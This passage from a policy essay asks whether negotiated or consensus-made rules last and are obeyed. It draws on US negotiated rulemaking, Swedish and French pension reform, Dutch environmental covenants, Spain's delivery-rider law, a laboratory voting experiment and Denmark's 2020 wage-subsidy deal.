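The sample probably makes negotiated rulemaking look better than it is. Seven of the eight negotiations in the first phase had ended successfully, and only six of the 101 respondents came from the one that failed. Kerwin and Langbein dropped the farmworker talks because they had trouble locating the participants. In preliminary results from the second phase, 85 percent of negotiators and 76 percent of participants in ordinary rulemaking said the benefits of taking part had at least equalled the costs, but the difference was not significant.

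Those costs fell unevenly. Participants in negotiated rulemaking spent nearly twice as much, relative to their resources, as participants in the ordinary process. Among environmental groups, 42 percent found it difficult to decide whether to join, compared with 23 percent of businesses. Businesses often said they already had all the information they needed, but no environmental representative said so. Some participants received money from the EPA for research or consultants. Freeman and Langbein found no sign that the disparity gave rich groups more influence than they have in ordinary rulemaking, though they relied on participants' perceptions, not an independent comparison of the rules.

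These results are compatible with Coglianese's. An average satisfaction score covers all the negotiators, but a single dissatisfied party or outsider can file a lawsuit. A company can think a rule much better than the one it would otherwise have faced and still object to one clause. Some environmental statutes allow only 45 to 120 days to challenge a rule, so organisations often sue to keep their options open while they continue talking to the agency, and a lawsuit does not always mean the relationship has broken down. The water suppliers' association sued for this reason and withdrew its case a few months later.

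Neither set of findings measures compliance. A firm can obey a rule while suing over it, or ignore a rule it accepted without complaint. Congress said in the 1990 Act that negotiation could make the affected parties less likely to resist enforcement, but researchers counted court filings and asked people for their opinions without checking whether factories and schools followed the rules. Evidence on compliance has to come from elsewhere, such as Dutch environmental agreements with industry or Spain's law on delivery riders.

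### Why agencies stopped volunteering

Negotiated rulemaking never became common. The 35 rules that agencies completed by 1996 were fewer than one in a thousand of the final rules issued since 1983, and use declined soon afterwards. Schuck and Kochevar updated a count by the legal scholar Jeffrey Lubbers:

| Period | New committees | Required by statute | Chosen by the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1999 | 63 | 23 | 40 |
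| 2000–2007 | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| December 2007–April 2013 | 13 | 11 | 2 |

Agencies had almost stopped using negotiated rulemaking when the choice was theirs. Lubbers blamed the initial expense of convening committees, the closure of the Administrative Conference in 1995 and a lack of support from the White House office that reviews regulations. He also suspected that agencies could get much of the information they wanted from informal meetings. Officials would presumably have kept choosing negotiation if they had seen it save a lot of time. They might still be wrong to avoid it, and Freeman and Langbein recommended using it more.

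Schuck and Kochevar, one of whom proposed a version of negotiated rulemaking in 1979, think it works best with a moderate number of easily identified parties whose interests are well defined and in conflict, so that they have something to trade. Their example of a poor fit is the No Child Left Behind Act, which required the Education Department to negotiate national rules on school standards and testing. Those rules affected parents, teachers, test publishers, churches and businesses, and it was hard to say who could speak for whom. In 2002 four non-profit organisations and a parent sued over the membership of an early committee. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2005 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Adding members can answer complaints about exclusion, but it makes the talks more expensive and a useful bargain less likely.

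### The department that has to negotiate

Congress has left the Education Department much less choice. Under a 1998 law, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department must negotiate all rules on federal student aid unless the Secretary finds that this would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Its six negotiated rules in Coglianese's sample took 415 days on average, well under half the EPA's figure, although the department reported no significant time saving over the ordinary procedure. In one of the early negotiations it gave the committee its own draft rules at the start, which probably helped it move quickly. Career colleges and loan companies still challenged several of its student-aid rules in court in the 1990s.

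The U.S. Department of Education moved faster still with its 2026 committee on accreditation, the outside approval colleges need before their students can receive federal aid. President Trump ordered a reform in April 2025, and the department held two public hearings within about a week. On January 26, 2026, it announced that it would form the committee, which met for one week in April and one in May. *ED Pushes Ahead on Accreditation Overhaul Despite Negotiator Pushback* (American Council on Education, 2026) reported that in the first week negotiators got through 97 pages of the department's 151-page draft and won mostly structural changes. Shortly before the second week, the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), in *Monitor Upcoming Negotiations of Education Department's AIM Committee to Inform Public Comments*, described deep divisions and doubts about reaching consensus on everything, and noted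 that a proposed rule would follow either way.

On May 21 the committee agreed on the whole package, 115 days after the department announced the committee and almost thirteen months after the president's order. According to *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM) Negotiated Rulemaking Session Two Recap*, by the trade association Career Education Colleges and Universities, every negotiator voted for it except those representing students and veterans.

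The shadow of hierarchy may explain why a committee so divided in April agreed in May. If so, its agreement is weaker evidence of support than the word "consensus" suggests. But the trade association also describes several revised drafts and many private meetings with officials, so some negotiators may have won concessions that mattered to them. The committee had agreed only on a proposal, which the department still had to publish for comment. The students' and veterans' groups could still oppose it in their comments and challenge the final rule in court.

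## Pension reform in Sweden and France

The American studies stop at the final rule, so they don't show whether negotiated rules last. Pensions are a better test because the promises in a pension law run for half a century, every new government has some reason to alter the law, and anyone can check decades later how much of it remains. Sweden replaced its public pension system in the 1990s through an agreement between five parties, and the new system is still in place. France raised its retirement age in 2023 without a final vote in the National Assembly, the lower house, and suspended the increase less than three years later.

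### How five Swedish parties made a deal

Könberg, the former social security minister who led the reform talks, recalled in *The Swedish Pension Reform* (2002) that few countries had found pensions as controversial as Sweden had. A referendum in 1957 produced no majority, and two years later the Social Democrats got their supplementary pension through parliament by a single vote. The pension was based on a person's fifteen best years of earnings out of thirty, which favoured those whose pay rose steeply. It also rose in line with prices, so its cost as a share of wages grew whenever the economy slowed.

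In November 1991 a new centre-right government set up a working group with members from all seven parties in parliament and Könberg as chair. The government excluded unions and employers from the group. They could comment, and the blue-collar unions had old ties to the Social Democrats, but no organisation whose members stood to lose from the end of the best-years rule had a seat, so none could block the change from within the group. The eventual deal therefore had broad support among parties but was not corporatist, and it is poor evidence about bargaining with organised interests.

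Five of the seven parties, holding 308 of the 349 seats, agreed on the main principles in early 1994, and parliament adopted them that June. The Social Democrats won the election in September and kept to the deal, although many of their own members disliked it. The main laws passed in June 1998, six and a half years after the group began work. The French government took about three months in 2023 to go from announcing its plan to signing the law. The five Swedish parties also kept a committee to oversee the reform. It became the Pension Group, where the parties still negotiate changes.

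### Accounts on paper and an automatic brake

*The Swedish Pension Reform Model* (Palmer, 2000) describes the central part of the new system as a notional defined contribution scheme. Each year 18.5 percent of a worker's pensionable income goes into the system. Of this, 2.5 points go into investment funds that the worker can choose. The other 16 points pay for today's pensioners, and the pension agency records the same amount in an account in the worker's name, which is called "notional" because it holds no money.

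The balance grows at the same rate as average incomes. At retirement the agency divides it by a number based mainly on life expectancy at that age, so if lives get longer, people must work longer or accept smaller monthly payments. A tax-funded guarantee tops up the pensions of people with low lifetime earnings. After retirement, the pension rises each year by the growth in average incomes minus about 1.6 percentage points, because the first payment already includes that much future growth.

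These rules do not make the system solvent by themselves. The workforce may shrink, or the reserve funds may lose value. In 2001 parliament therefore added the automatic balancing mechanism, usually called the brake. Each year the agency calculates a balance ratio

$$B = \frac{C + F}{D}$$

where *C* is the estimated value of future contributions, *F* the reserve funds and *D* the pensions already promised. If *B* falls below 1, the agency multiplies the yearly adjustment by it:

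$$\text{new pension} = \text{old pension} \times \frac{1+g}{1.016} \times B$$

If average incomes grow by 3 percent (*g* = 0.03), a monthly pension of 10,000 kronor would normally rise to 10,138 kronor. With a balance ratio of 0.98, it falls to 9,935 kronor instead. The cut does not require a vote. When the ratio recovers, pensions grow faster than usual until they are back on their original path.

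The brake was triggered after the 2008 financial crisis, in which the reserve funds lost more than a fifth of their value. Under the original formula, pensions would have fallen by about 4.5 percent in 2010, an election year. The Pension Group agreed to use a three-year average of the funds' value instead, which reduced the fall to 3.0 percent. Pensions fell again by 4.3 percent in 2011 and 2.7 percent in 2014, and did not return to the normal path until 2018. The government cut pensioners' income tax, which offset part of the loss. Parliament later softened the brake permanently, so that only a third of any shortfall takes effect in a year.

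The mechanism worked as intended in that pensions fell three times without a vote to cut them. But the parties rewrote the formula the first time it was about to lower pensions. *The Swedish pension system after twenty years* (Weaver and Willén, 2014) concludes that such a reform can last in a supportive political environment but is still vulnerable to electoral pressure against visible cuts. It also helped that the parties all accepted one number as the measure of the problem. Such a number is much easier to find for a pension fund than for a new hazard. Where no formula will work, negotiators can agree in advance on a faster way to decide, as governments did in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

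### What has survived in Sweden

Sweden's pension system still had the accounts, the link to life expectancy, the individual funds and the brake in 2026, after changes of government in 2006, 2014 and 2022. The parties have changed much else. Under a December 2017 agreement, the minimum age for drawing the earnings-related pension rose in steps from 61 to 64 between 2020 and 2026, and the age for the guarantee pension rose from 65 to 67. After frauds at several of the individual funds, parliament also voted to replace the open fund market with one in which a public agency selects the funds.

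The Pension Group has not controlled every pension decision. In 2022 the Social Democratic government raised the guarantee pension with the votes of the Left, the Greens and the Centre Party, over the protests of the other parties to the original deal. The group stayed together, and by June 2026 it had members from every party in parliament, including the Left, which had stayed outside the 1994 agreement. That month the members agreed to set up an inquiry into all basic protection for pensioners, according to the government press release *Pensionsgruppen överens* (Regeringskansliet, 2026).

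### France's retirement age

The French government announced in January 2023 that it would raise the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64. All the main unions opposed it. Ministers put the change into a social security budget bill, for which the constitution limits debate to fifty days. The Senate passed the bill, but the government could not count on a majority in the National Assembly. On March 16 it used Article 49.3 of the constitution, under which a bill passes without a vote unless the Assembly brings down the government. The government survived the no-confidence motion by nine votes, according to The Conversation's *French government's long record of bypassing parliament*. The Constitutional Council called the combination of procedures unusual but upheld it, and the age began to rise that September.

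In 2024 President Macron called early elections, which further weakened his already outnumbered camp in the Assembly. Sébastien Lecornu, the third prime minister after that vote, needed the Socialists to pass a social security budget for 2026. He offered them a suspension of the pension reform, at the risk of losing centrist and conservative allies (Hallam, *France*, 2025). The Assembly approved the suspension by 255 votes to 146 (Reuters, *French lawmakers vote to approve suspension of unpopular pension reform*, 2025), and on December 16 it adopted the whole budget by 247 to 232.

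The suspension, which runs until January 2028, is narrower than the word suggests. These are the minimum ages that Service Public's *Suspension of pension reform* (2026), an official guide, gives for pensions starting from September 2026:

| Born | Under the 2023 law | After the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 63 years | 62 years 9 months |
| January–March 1965 | 63 years 3 months | 62 years 9 months |
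| April–December 1965 | 63 years 3 months | 63 years |
| 1966 | 63 years 6 months | 63 years 3 months |
| 1967 | 63 years 9 months | 63 years 6 months |
| 1968 | 64 years | 63 years 9 months |
| 1969 | 64 years | 64 years |

The suspension lets most of the people affected retire three months earlier than under the 2023 law. Nobody's retirement age returns to 62, and the age of 64 remains in law for people born from 1969. The head of the state pension fund expected the suspension to add about 70,000 retirements in 2026, according to RTL's *70.000 néo-retraités supplémentaires* (2026). Parliament has delayed the 2023 reform but not yet undone it, so the reform has been durable so far if durability means that a rule's main content survives.

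It is unclear whether the suspension will last. In November 2026 the Senate's right-wing majority voted, against the government's advice, to restore the reform in full in the 2027 social security budget. A joint parliamentary committee failed to agree on November 26 (Jacquot, 2026, *Budget 2027 de la Sécurité sociale*). On December 8 Lecornu announced that he would use Article 49.3 to pass the budget, this time without a deal with the Socialists (Nutarelli, 2026, *Budget de la Sécu*). The suspension was still in force then. Since France elects a president in spring 2027, the next government will probably decide what happens when the suspension expires.

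### Did agreement make the difference?

So far the pair fits the theory. The Swedish parties negotiated slowly and their rule lasted, while the French government acted fast and lost control of its rule. Other pension reforms fit less well:

| Reform | How it was made | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1959 | one-vote majority | lasted until the reform of the 1990s |
| France, 1993 | government alone, after courting the unions | main rules kept |
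| Poland, 1999 | left and right governments in turn, with broad support | notional accounts kept; the state took about half the private funds' assets in 2014 |
| Italy, 2007 | government and unions | a stricter law replaced it in 2011 |
| France, 2010 | government majority, over strikes | next government kept the higher age |
| Spain, 2011 | government, unions and employers | age still rising to 67 by 2027 |
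| Italy, 2011 | emergency government, over union objections | age of 67 kept, with temporary exceptions |
| Spain, 2013 | single-party majority | repealed in 2021 |

These cases were not chosen at random, so counting them would prove nothing, but they do show that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reform to last. Spain comes closest to a fair comparison because it made two reforms two years apart, and the negotiated one survived while the imposed one did not. In Italy, by contrast, an imposed law replaced a negotiated one and outlasted several governments that included its critics.

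The French reform of 1993 is a difficult case for supporters of consensus. Édouard Balladur's government raised the contribution period for a full private-sector pension from 37.5 to 40 years and based pensions on the best 25 years of pay instead of the best 10. According to AFP's *The 30-year battle to reform France's pension system*, the reform met little resistance because it left public-sector pensions alone. The 25-year rule was still in force at the end of 2025, when the government was planning to relax it slightly for mothers. The government wrote the reform itself, but the reform was only partly imposed, because it also gave the unions a separate fund they had wanted to pay for benefits that workers' contributions had not earned.

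In 2010 Nicolas Sarkozy's government imposed a rise in the retirement age from 60 to 62 despite large strikes. The age rose quickly, by four and then five months for each birth year from 1951 to 1955, according to *Postponing the retirement age and employment rate for seniors*, a study from the French statistics office. The Socialists had opposed the change, but when they took office in 2012 they let some people who had started work young retire at 60 and kept 62 for everyone else.

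Money probably explains much of this. A party can promise in opposition to lower the retirement age, but in office it has to find the money, so even hostile successors tend to keep a reform that saves a lot. The 2023 reform also saved money, but the government that passed it had no majority of its own, and the 2024 elections weakened it further while the retirement age was still rising. A party that wanted to stop the increase then held the deciding votes. Sarkozy had a majority in 2010, and the increase was well under way by the time he lost power. A firm majority may help a rule survive its early years as much as broad agreement does.

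The reforms that lasted are also a selected sample. In 1995 strikes forced Prime Minister Alain Juppé to drop his plan for public-sector pensions, so its durability was never tested. Governments can mostly impose reforms only when the opposition is weak, and that same weakness may protect the law after it passes.

Sweden had the advantage of reserve funds worth several years of pension payments, which softened the transition. It also phased the change in very slowly. According to OECD's *Pensions at a Glance 2007* (2007), people born between 1938 and 1953 receive pensions under a mix of old and new rules, and only those born from 1954 are wholly under the new ones, so few voters near retirement lost much at once. Bergh and Erlingsson (2025), in *Retrenchment without liberalisation*, trace Sweden's capacity for reform in the 1980s and 1990s to pragmatic parties, inquiries that built consensus,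 and close ties between policymakers and academics. Parties like these would find it easier to reach an agreement and to leave it alone afterwards, so the agreement itself may have done little to make the reform last.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the pact added something to Sweden's general habit of consensus. First, when the Social Democrats entered government in 1994, their members were discontented and no law had yet passed. That was the easiest time to walk away, but they kept to the agreement. Second, Bergh and Erlingsson argue that Swedish politics has since become less consensual. If consensual politics were all that held the pension deal together, the deal should have weakened too, yet the Pension Group has gained members. Neither point shows how large the effect is. The more limited claim, that a pact is safer when it includes the parties likely to form the next government,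 seems well supported. That gives no reason to expect the same from a deal between companies and campaign groups, which do not alternate in government.

### When a lasting rule no longer fits

In *The Swedish pension reform*, Scherman (2003) objected to the new system's automatic operation, which others admired. He thought politicians should remain responsible for a fair balance between generations, and complained that the system put all the financial and demographic risk on individuals and was meant to run automatically indefinitely. It proved less automatic than he feared, since politicians intervened in 2010, but they did so to protect current pensioners from a cut, at some cost to the system's finances.

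The Pension Group has moved at very different speeds. It changed the brake within about a year of the crash, when every party wanted to avoid the cut. Raising the pension ages took far longer, even though everyone could see that people were living longer, because this change had a visible drawback. A government inquiry started in 2011 and reported in 2013, and the parties agreed in 2017. The first increase came in 2020, and the age for the guarantee pension reached 67 only in 2026. As in the veto-player model, the pace depended on the party that wanted the change least.

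This kind of delay is more tolerable for a slow-moving problem like ageing, especially when a formula already adjusts each new pension to life expectancy. But the formula did not change the rules of occupational pensions, which unions and employers negotiate separately. Weaver and Willén found that the structure of these pensions was a major barrier to longer working lives. Years later, employers could still stop paying into them when a worker turned 65. Proletären's *Pensionsuppgörelse efter LO:s strejkhot* reported in November 2026 that, after a strike threat, unions and employers had agreed to raise the limit to 67 from January 2028, two years after the state's own pension age reached 67.

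## Dutch environmental covenants and Spain's delivery-rider law

Pension laws are a poor test of compliance because the state pays the pensions itself and few people can disobey. Limits on factory pollution and rules on hiring delivery riders, by contrast, work only if companies change what they do. Dutch ministries negotiated pollution cuts with whole industries from the 1980s on, and Spain's government agreed a law on delivery riders with unions and employers in 2021. In both cases, there is evidence of how companies behaved afterwards, which is a better measure of compliance than the number of lawsuits.

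### How a covenant worked

A covenant was a written agreement between the Dutch government and an industry on environmental targets. The government signed more than a hundred of them. According to the European Environment Agency, it had come to think it could get results more easily by winning industry's commitment and using its expertise than by legislating in every case.

The most systematic set of Dutch environmental covenants followed the National Environmental Policy Plan of 1989. It covered eleven sectors, including chemicals, basic metals, dairy and meat, which together caused 80 to 90 percent of industrial pollution. *De toekomst van Doelgroepenbeleid Milieu en Industrie (DMI)* (Van Swigchem, Singels and colleagues, 2004), a study for the Dutch provinces, describes the procedure. The government and the sector's trade association wrote targets for 2000 and 2010 into a declaration of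 intent, which individual companies could sign. Each signatory drew up a plan of the measures it would take every four years and reported on progress every year. The province or municipality that issued the company's environmental permit had to approve the plan and was then meant to write the definite measures into the permit, which would make them legally binding.

The permit was also the fallback. If a company refused to sign, or signed and did too little, the authority was supposed to use the permit to force a comparable effort. On paper, a company could not escape the targets by staying out. Signing gave it more freedom to choose its own measures and timetable, and a clearer idea of what the government would want ten years later.

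The associations of provinces and municipalities were parties to the covenants, alongside the ministries and the trade associations. Environmental groups were sceptical at first, because outsiders had no role in the negotiations, but later warmed to the method. The talks were sometimes slow. The rubber and plastics industry did not sign its covenant until 2000, eleven years after the policy plan.

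### Who signed, and who filed a plan

Van Swigchem and colleagues collected these figures for 2001 and early 2002:

| Sector | Companies that could take part | Signed | Signatories that filed their plan or report on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic metals | 37 | 37 (100%) | 70% |
| Paper and board | 27 | 27 (100%) | 78% |
| Dairy | 72 | 67 (93%) | 84% |
| Chemicals | 132 | 112 (85%) | 86% |
| Textiles and carpets | 76 | 47 (62%) | 43% |
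| Rubber and plastics | 116 | 68 (about 60%) | not given |
| Meat | 309 | 183 (59%) | 21% |

Dutch environmental covenants worked best in sectors with a few dozen fairly large companies. In metal and electrical engineering, which had about 18,000 companies, a separate law required only 18 to file an environmental report. Many small firms had never heard of their covenant or had nobody to write a plan.

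The authorities were meant to act as a safety net for the covenants, but a 2003 study of sectors suspected of free riding found that they mostly failed in that role. Municipalities gave priority to firms that were breaking environmental law over those that had only failed to write a plan. Another study, of the textile, dairy and printing industries, found that the threat of the permit was crucial to the policy, but that many covenant companies still broke their permit conditions.

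### Did companies comply because the targets were easy?

The Dutch environment ministry commissioned the University of Twente to evaluate 59 covenants, and the university reported in 2003. Bressers, de Bruijn and Lulofs (2009), in *Environmental negotiated agreements in the Netherlands*, used this evaluation to reach a generally positive verdict. The researchers assessed how ambitious each covenant was and whether companies complied, reached the goals and changed their behaviour. They relied heavily on the views of people who had been involved, and did not measure how much pollution the covenants had prevented.

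*Voluntary agreements as a way to stimulate industrial environmental management* (2013) reports that compliance was no worse under the more ambitious covenants, and that these covenants changed companies' behaviour more. This is useful evidence against the suspicion that compliance was good because industry had negotiated targets it would have met anyway. But the same kind of respondent judged both ambition and compliance, and someone pleased with a covenant may rate it highly on both, which would hide a trade-off between them. Industries may also have accepted ambitious targets mainly where they already knew how to meet them.

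The emissions figures are harder to dismiss. By 2000, five of the covenant sectors had met their targets for 25 of 31 air pollutants and all 35 water pollutants. They had also met all four acid rain targets, while industry as a whole had met two. Tweede Kamer's *Milieubeleid 2002–2009* (2010), a letter from the environment minister to the lower house of parliament, reports that industry had reached the 2010 targets for 18 of 31 priority air pollutants, with cuts of 80 to 90 percent since 1985. Those cuts are substantial, though the minister's description of the targets as "largely" met is generous for air pollution.

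It is less clear that the covenants caused these results. Van Swigchem and colleagues give the covenants much of the credit for the results up to 2000, because few other policies affected the same emissions before then. The main exception was the international ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. Arentsen (2001) found in *Negotiated environmental governance in the Netherlands* that the Dutch model performed no better than the European average. Companies in a separate series of energy-efficiency covenants generally met their goals between 2013 and 2020, but CE Delft's *Ex-post evaluation of energy efficiency covenants MJA3 and MEE* found no hard evidence that the covenants were the reason, and advised against continuing them in their existing form.

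Progress under the covenants slowed once companies had adopted the best available technology. By 2004 most basic-metals and paper companies had done so but were still likely to miss some of their 2010 targets, and provincial officials did not expect them to go further than European law required. The covenants produced hardly any new technology. They helped average companies catch up but did less for those well ahead or far behind. The weaker effect on the companies furthest behind is a serious limitation for frontier AI if the danger comes mainly from the least careful company.

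The best predictors of a covenant's success were a strong trade association willing and able to act for its members, and an industry sensitive about its environmental image. Bressers, de Bruijn and colleagues (2011), in *Negotiation-based Policy Instruments and Performance*, add the attitudes of managers and attention to keeping costs low. The Twente evaluators also thought that officials needed a credible alternative in case the talks failed and commitments they could enforce once the covenant was signed, another example of the shadow of hierarchy.

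In 2010 the minister decided against a new round of covenants. European rules by then covered most of the subjects and left little room for national agreements, and the parties to the covenants agreed with her. She thought the covenants had anticipated this legislation and eased the move to it.

### Spain's law on delivery riders

Spain's covenant-like bargain became a statute, so it applied to every delivery company from the start. In September 2020 the Supreme Court held that a rider for the Barcelona delivery company Glovo was an employee, not a self-employed contractor as Glovo claimed. On October 28 the government opened talks with the two main union confederations, CCOO and UGT, and the employers' associations CEOE and CEPYME. They reached agreement on March 10, 2021, according to the official gazette (BOE 2021). The government turned the agreement into a decree-law on May 11, and it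 took effect on August 12.

The talks took 133 days, and the law took effect 288 days after they began, less than half the median for the American negotiated rules that Coglianese counted. The negotiators had plenty of practice, since this was, according to Social Europe, the eighth agreement between the government, unions and employers in fifteen months. The Supreme Court had also settled much of the argument in advance. If the talks had failed, riders could still have cited its ruling in court, so the employers' associations gave up little by signing.

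Under the decree, anyone who delivers goods for a company that manages the work through a digital platform is presumed to be an employee. The decree also gives workers' elected representatives in any company, not only in delivery, the right to be told by the company the parameters, rules and instructions used by algorithms and AI systems that affect working conditions, hiring or dismissal.

To reach agreement, the unions gave up some of what they wanted. The government had meant to cover all falsely self-employed platform workers, but after months of deadlock the parties narrowed the presumption to delivery, Brave New Europe reported. Employers also won a delay before the law applied, and Brave New Europe's *Union anger as Riders Law finally decreed in Spain* describes unions' fears that companies would use it to disconnect riders from their apps. In August 2026 the labour ministry began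 a consultation on extending the law to all platforms because a European directive gave Spain until December 2, 2026 to do so, according to RTVE's *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública para ampliar la aplicación de la Ley* (2026).

### Glovo's three years of resistance

The delivery companies responded in different ways. Just Eat hired riders and signed a collective agreement with CCOO and UGT. Deliveroo left Spain. Uber Eats moved its deliveries to subcontractors that employed the riders. Glovo took on some riders as employees but kept most of them self-employed under a redesigned contract, which it argued gave them real independence.

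The labour inspectorate fined Glovo 79 million euros in September 2022 and another 57 million in January 2023. Meanwhile Uber Eats complained that Glovo was competing unfairly, and in 2022 it went back to using self-employed riders. At the end of that year parliament made it a crime for a company to keep workers on false self-employed terms after the authorities had penalised it or ordered it to stop. Prosecutors then opened a case against Óscar Pierre, Glovo's founder and chief executive.

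Glovo announced on December 2, 2024 that it would employ its riders, more than three years after the law took effect and one day before Pierre was due to testify. Delivery Hero, Glovo's German owner, said it wanted to avoid further legal uncertainty. The timing suggests that the fines and the criminal case strongly influenced the decision, and there is no sign that the tripartite agreement did.

The change did not end the prosecution. In July 2026, Pierre's lawyers asked the court to drop the case and accused the labour inspectorate of bias (Público, *El jefe de Glovo pide el archivo de la causa*, 2026). On September 4, prosecutors asked the judge to send him to trial (Solé Altimira, *La Fiscalía pide llevar a juicio al fundador de Glovo*, 2026). On September 22, the judge moved the case to the last step before trial. The judge reasoned that Glovo had kept the same relationship with its riders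 despite rulings requiring it to hire them (Público, *El juez deja a un paso de juicio al jefe de Glovo*, 2026). Pierre has not been convicted.

The same dispute left a gap in the algorithm clause. The right to information belongs to employees' elected representatives, and self-employed riders have none. As long as Glovo treated most of its riders as contractors, those riders could not use the part of the law that covered the software assigning their work.

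### Who was in the room

CEOE represents employers in every industry. Most of its members had no reason to defend self-employed delivery work, and some competed with companies that relied on it. The delivery platforms had no seat of their own in the negotiations, and Social Europe mentions disputes inside CEOE before it signed the agreement. Some riders wanted to remain self-employed and demonstrated against the law, but they had no seat either, since CCOO and UGT mainly organise employees.

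The organisational explanation for good compliance, in which an association answers for its members' behaviour, therefore didn't apply. CEOE could sign for employers in general but could not make Glovo hire anyone. A Dutch paper industry association was much better placed to answer for its members, because it represented 27 companies in one line of business, and all 27 had signed.

The companies' business models probably explain why Glovo resisted and Just Eat complied better than the talks do. Just Eat had no seat of its own either, but Glovo depended on self-employed riders, and employing them was expensive. Giving Glovo a seat might have produced a weaker law, or no law at all.

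### A fine that players chose for themselves

Neither country can show whether people obey a rule more readily because they helped choose it, since nobody imposed the same rule on a comparable group. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, made that comparison in a laboratory. They put students into groups of four and paired them at random within the group for ten rounds of a game. In each round both players chose to cooperate or defect, and earned points accordingly. After ten rounds, the group voted on whether to fine a player who defected against someone who cooperated. The fine was 12 points:

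| A player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, without the fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. With it, cooperating is the better reply to a partner who cooperates, and defecting is still the better reply to one who defects. The fine therefore makes cooperation possible for self-interested players, but only if they trust each other. If a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns 10 + 40*p* points on average and defecting earns 40 + 8*p*, so cooperation pays when

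$$p > \frac{30}{32} \approx 0.94$$

Selection makes it hard to test the effect of a vote. Suppose people who vote for the fine cooperate 70 percent of the time and those who vote against it 40 percent, no matter who introduced it. If half of all players favour the fine, groups that have it imposed on them will cooperate 55 percent of the time. Groups that vote it in will contain more supporters. If three-quarters of their members favour it, they will cooperate 62.5 percent of the time, and the vote will seem to have raised cooperation even though it had no effect.

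To get around this, the experimenters had every group vote and then let a computer decide at random whether the vote counted. If it did not, the computer chose at random whether to introduce the fine. The players learned whether the vote had counted, but not how the others had voted. Because the experimenters knew everyone's vote, they could compare people who had voted the same way and played under the same fine, differing only in whether their group or the computer had chosen it. The fine's effect on the rate of cooperation was about 40 percent greater when the group had chosen it.

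That is good evidence that the way a rule comes about can change behaviour. A plausible reason is that players can infer from a successful vote, but not from a computer's random decision, that others in the group probably want to cooperate. This matters a great deal when cooperation requires 94 percent confidence. *The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, is consistent with this explanation. It still found the effect after reweighting the 2010 data by each voter type's share of the whole population, but found none in a second experiment, in which people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort.

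Dal Bó, in *Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions*, reviews other studies in which democratic choice affected behaviour, but cautions that people's support for a rule that would benefit them all may depend on whether they understand the game they are playing. The 2010 experiment also used a majority vote, so it compares democratic choice with imposition and provides no evidence for consensus over majority rule. A parliament's vote might change citizens' behaviour as much as a negotiated agreement would, or neither might change it, since most of the people affected take part only through representatives.

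### The company that did not take part

In the experiment, every player had a vote, and the computer automatically deducted the fine from anyone who owed it. In a real negotiation, a company can stay out and promise nothing, and somebody has to catch it if it breaks the rules. One such holdout may also lead others to defect. In the game's groups of four, a player who knows that one of the other three always defects can expect a cooperative partner at most two times in three, far below the 94 percent needed to make cooperation worthwhile. A self-interested player would then defect as well. Uber Eats did much the same when it went back to self-employed riders while Glovo was still using them.

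A negotiated rule can reach companies that never agreed to it if the government turns it into law for everyone, as Spain did, or holds non-signatories to an equivalent standard, as the Dutch permits were meant to do. Voluntary commitments by AI companies have no such backing unless a government supplies it. Both methods depend on officials who are willing and able to act against such companies before the harm is done. Dutch municipalities mostly did not try, and although Spain's inspectors did, the largest holdout did not give way until the end of 2024.

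## Denmark's wage agreement of March 2020

In March 2020, three days after the announcement of a national lockdown, the Danish government, unions and employers agreed on a scheme that paid most of the wages of workers whom companies would otherwise have dismissed. By comparison, their Spanish counterparts took 133 days to agree on a law for delivery riders. The Danish agreement shows that consensus can be quick. But governments that negotiated much less also got wage subsidies out quickly that spring, and Danish unions and employers had made no comparable deal with the government after the 2008 financial crisis.

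### From lockdown to subsidy

After announcing the lockdown on March 11, the government negotiated with one union confederation, FH, and one employers' confederation, DA. A press report in *Resumeer marts 2020* (2020), a news digest from FAOS, a University of Copenhagen research centre on employment relations, called the talks "record-fast".

| Date in 2020 | Days after the announcement | Event |
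|---|---|---|
| March 14 | 3 | The government, FH and DA sign the agreement |
| March 17 | 6 | Parliament's finance committee approves the money |
| March 24 | 13 | Parliament passes an act under an emergency procedure |
| March 25 | 14 | The finance committee approves a corrected version of the scheme |
| March 30 | 19 | The three parties raise the subsidy |

Erhvervsministeriet's *Aktstykke nr. 117* (2020), the business ministry's second funding request, had to clarify how the first version applied to apprentices and to companies whose staff had accepted a temporary pay cut. By March 30, more than 11,000 companies had applied, according to Erhvervsministeriet's *Aftale om styrkelse af trepartsaftalen om midlertidig lønkompensationsordning* (2020). The scheme covered wages from March 9, two days before the lockdown announcement, so a company that sent its staff home immediately could claim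 for the whole period.

A private company qualified for the wage subsidy if it faced laying off at least 30 percent of its staff or more than 50 people. *Tripartite agreement on temporary wage compensation for private sector employees* (2020), an English translation from the European Trade Union Confederation, sets out what each side contributed. The state paid 75 percent of a salaried employee's wages, up to 23,000 kroner a month (about 3,080 euros), and 90 percent for other workers, up to 26,000 kroner. The company paid the rest, so employees kept their full pay, and it could not dismiss anyone for economic reasons while it received the subsidy. Employees could not work during that time, and each gave up five days of holiday or time off in lieu. Anyone without enough leave had to take unpaid days or use some of the next year's holiday.

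For a salaried employee earning *w* kroner a month, the state's share was therefore

$$S = \min(0.75\,w,\ 23{,}000)$$

Erhvervsministeriet (2020) gave the example of a factory that sends home 60 of its 500 workers, each on 34,000 kroner a month. Three-quarters of that wage is 25,500 kroner, so the factory received the maximum of 23,000 per worker and paid the other 11,000. On March 30 the parties raised both caps to 30,000 kroner, which cut the factory's share to 8,500 per worker.

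Unions also helped check the claims. A company had to document that it had sent the workers home, partly with a statement from the workplace's union representative if there was one. If there was none, the relevant union could object.

Every party in parliament backed the scheme, DA reports, and it had supported about 220,000 employees by the end of May. The opposition party Venstre voted for the funding but complained that the threshold shut out small firms that needed to save only a few jobs. It also wanted quicker help for freelancers and the self-employed, whom the wage agreement did not cover. The authorities amended several of the emergency schemes after journalists and interest groups pointed out gaps (Soested and Munkholm 2020, in *COVID-19 and Labour Law*).

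### A tool for some occasions

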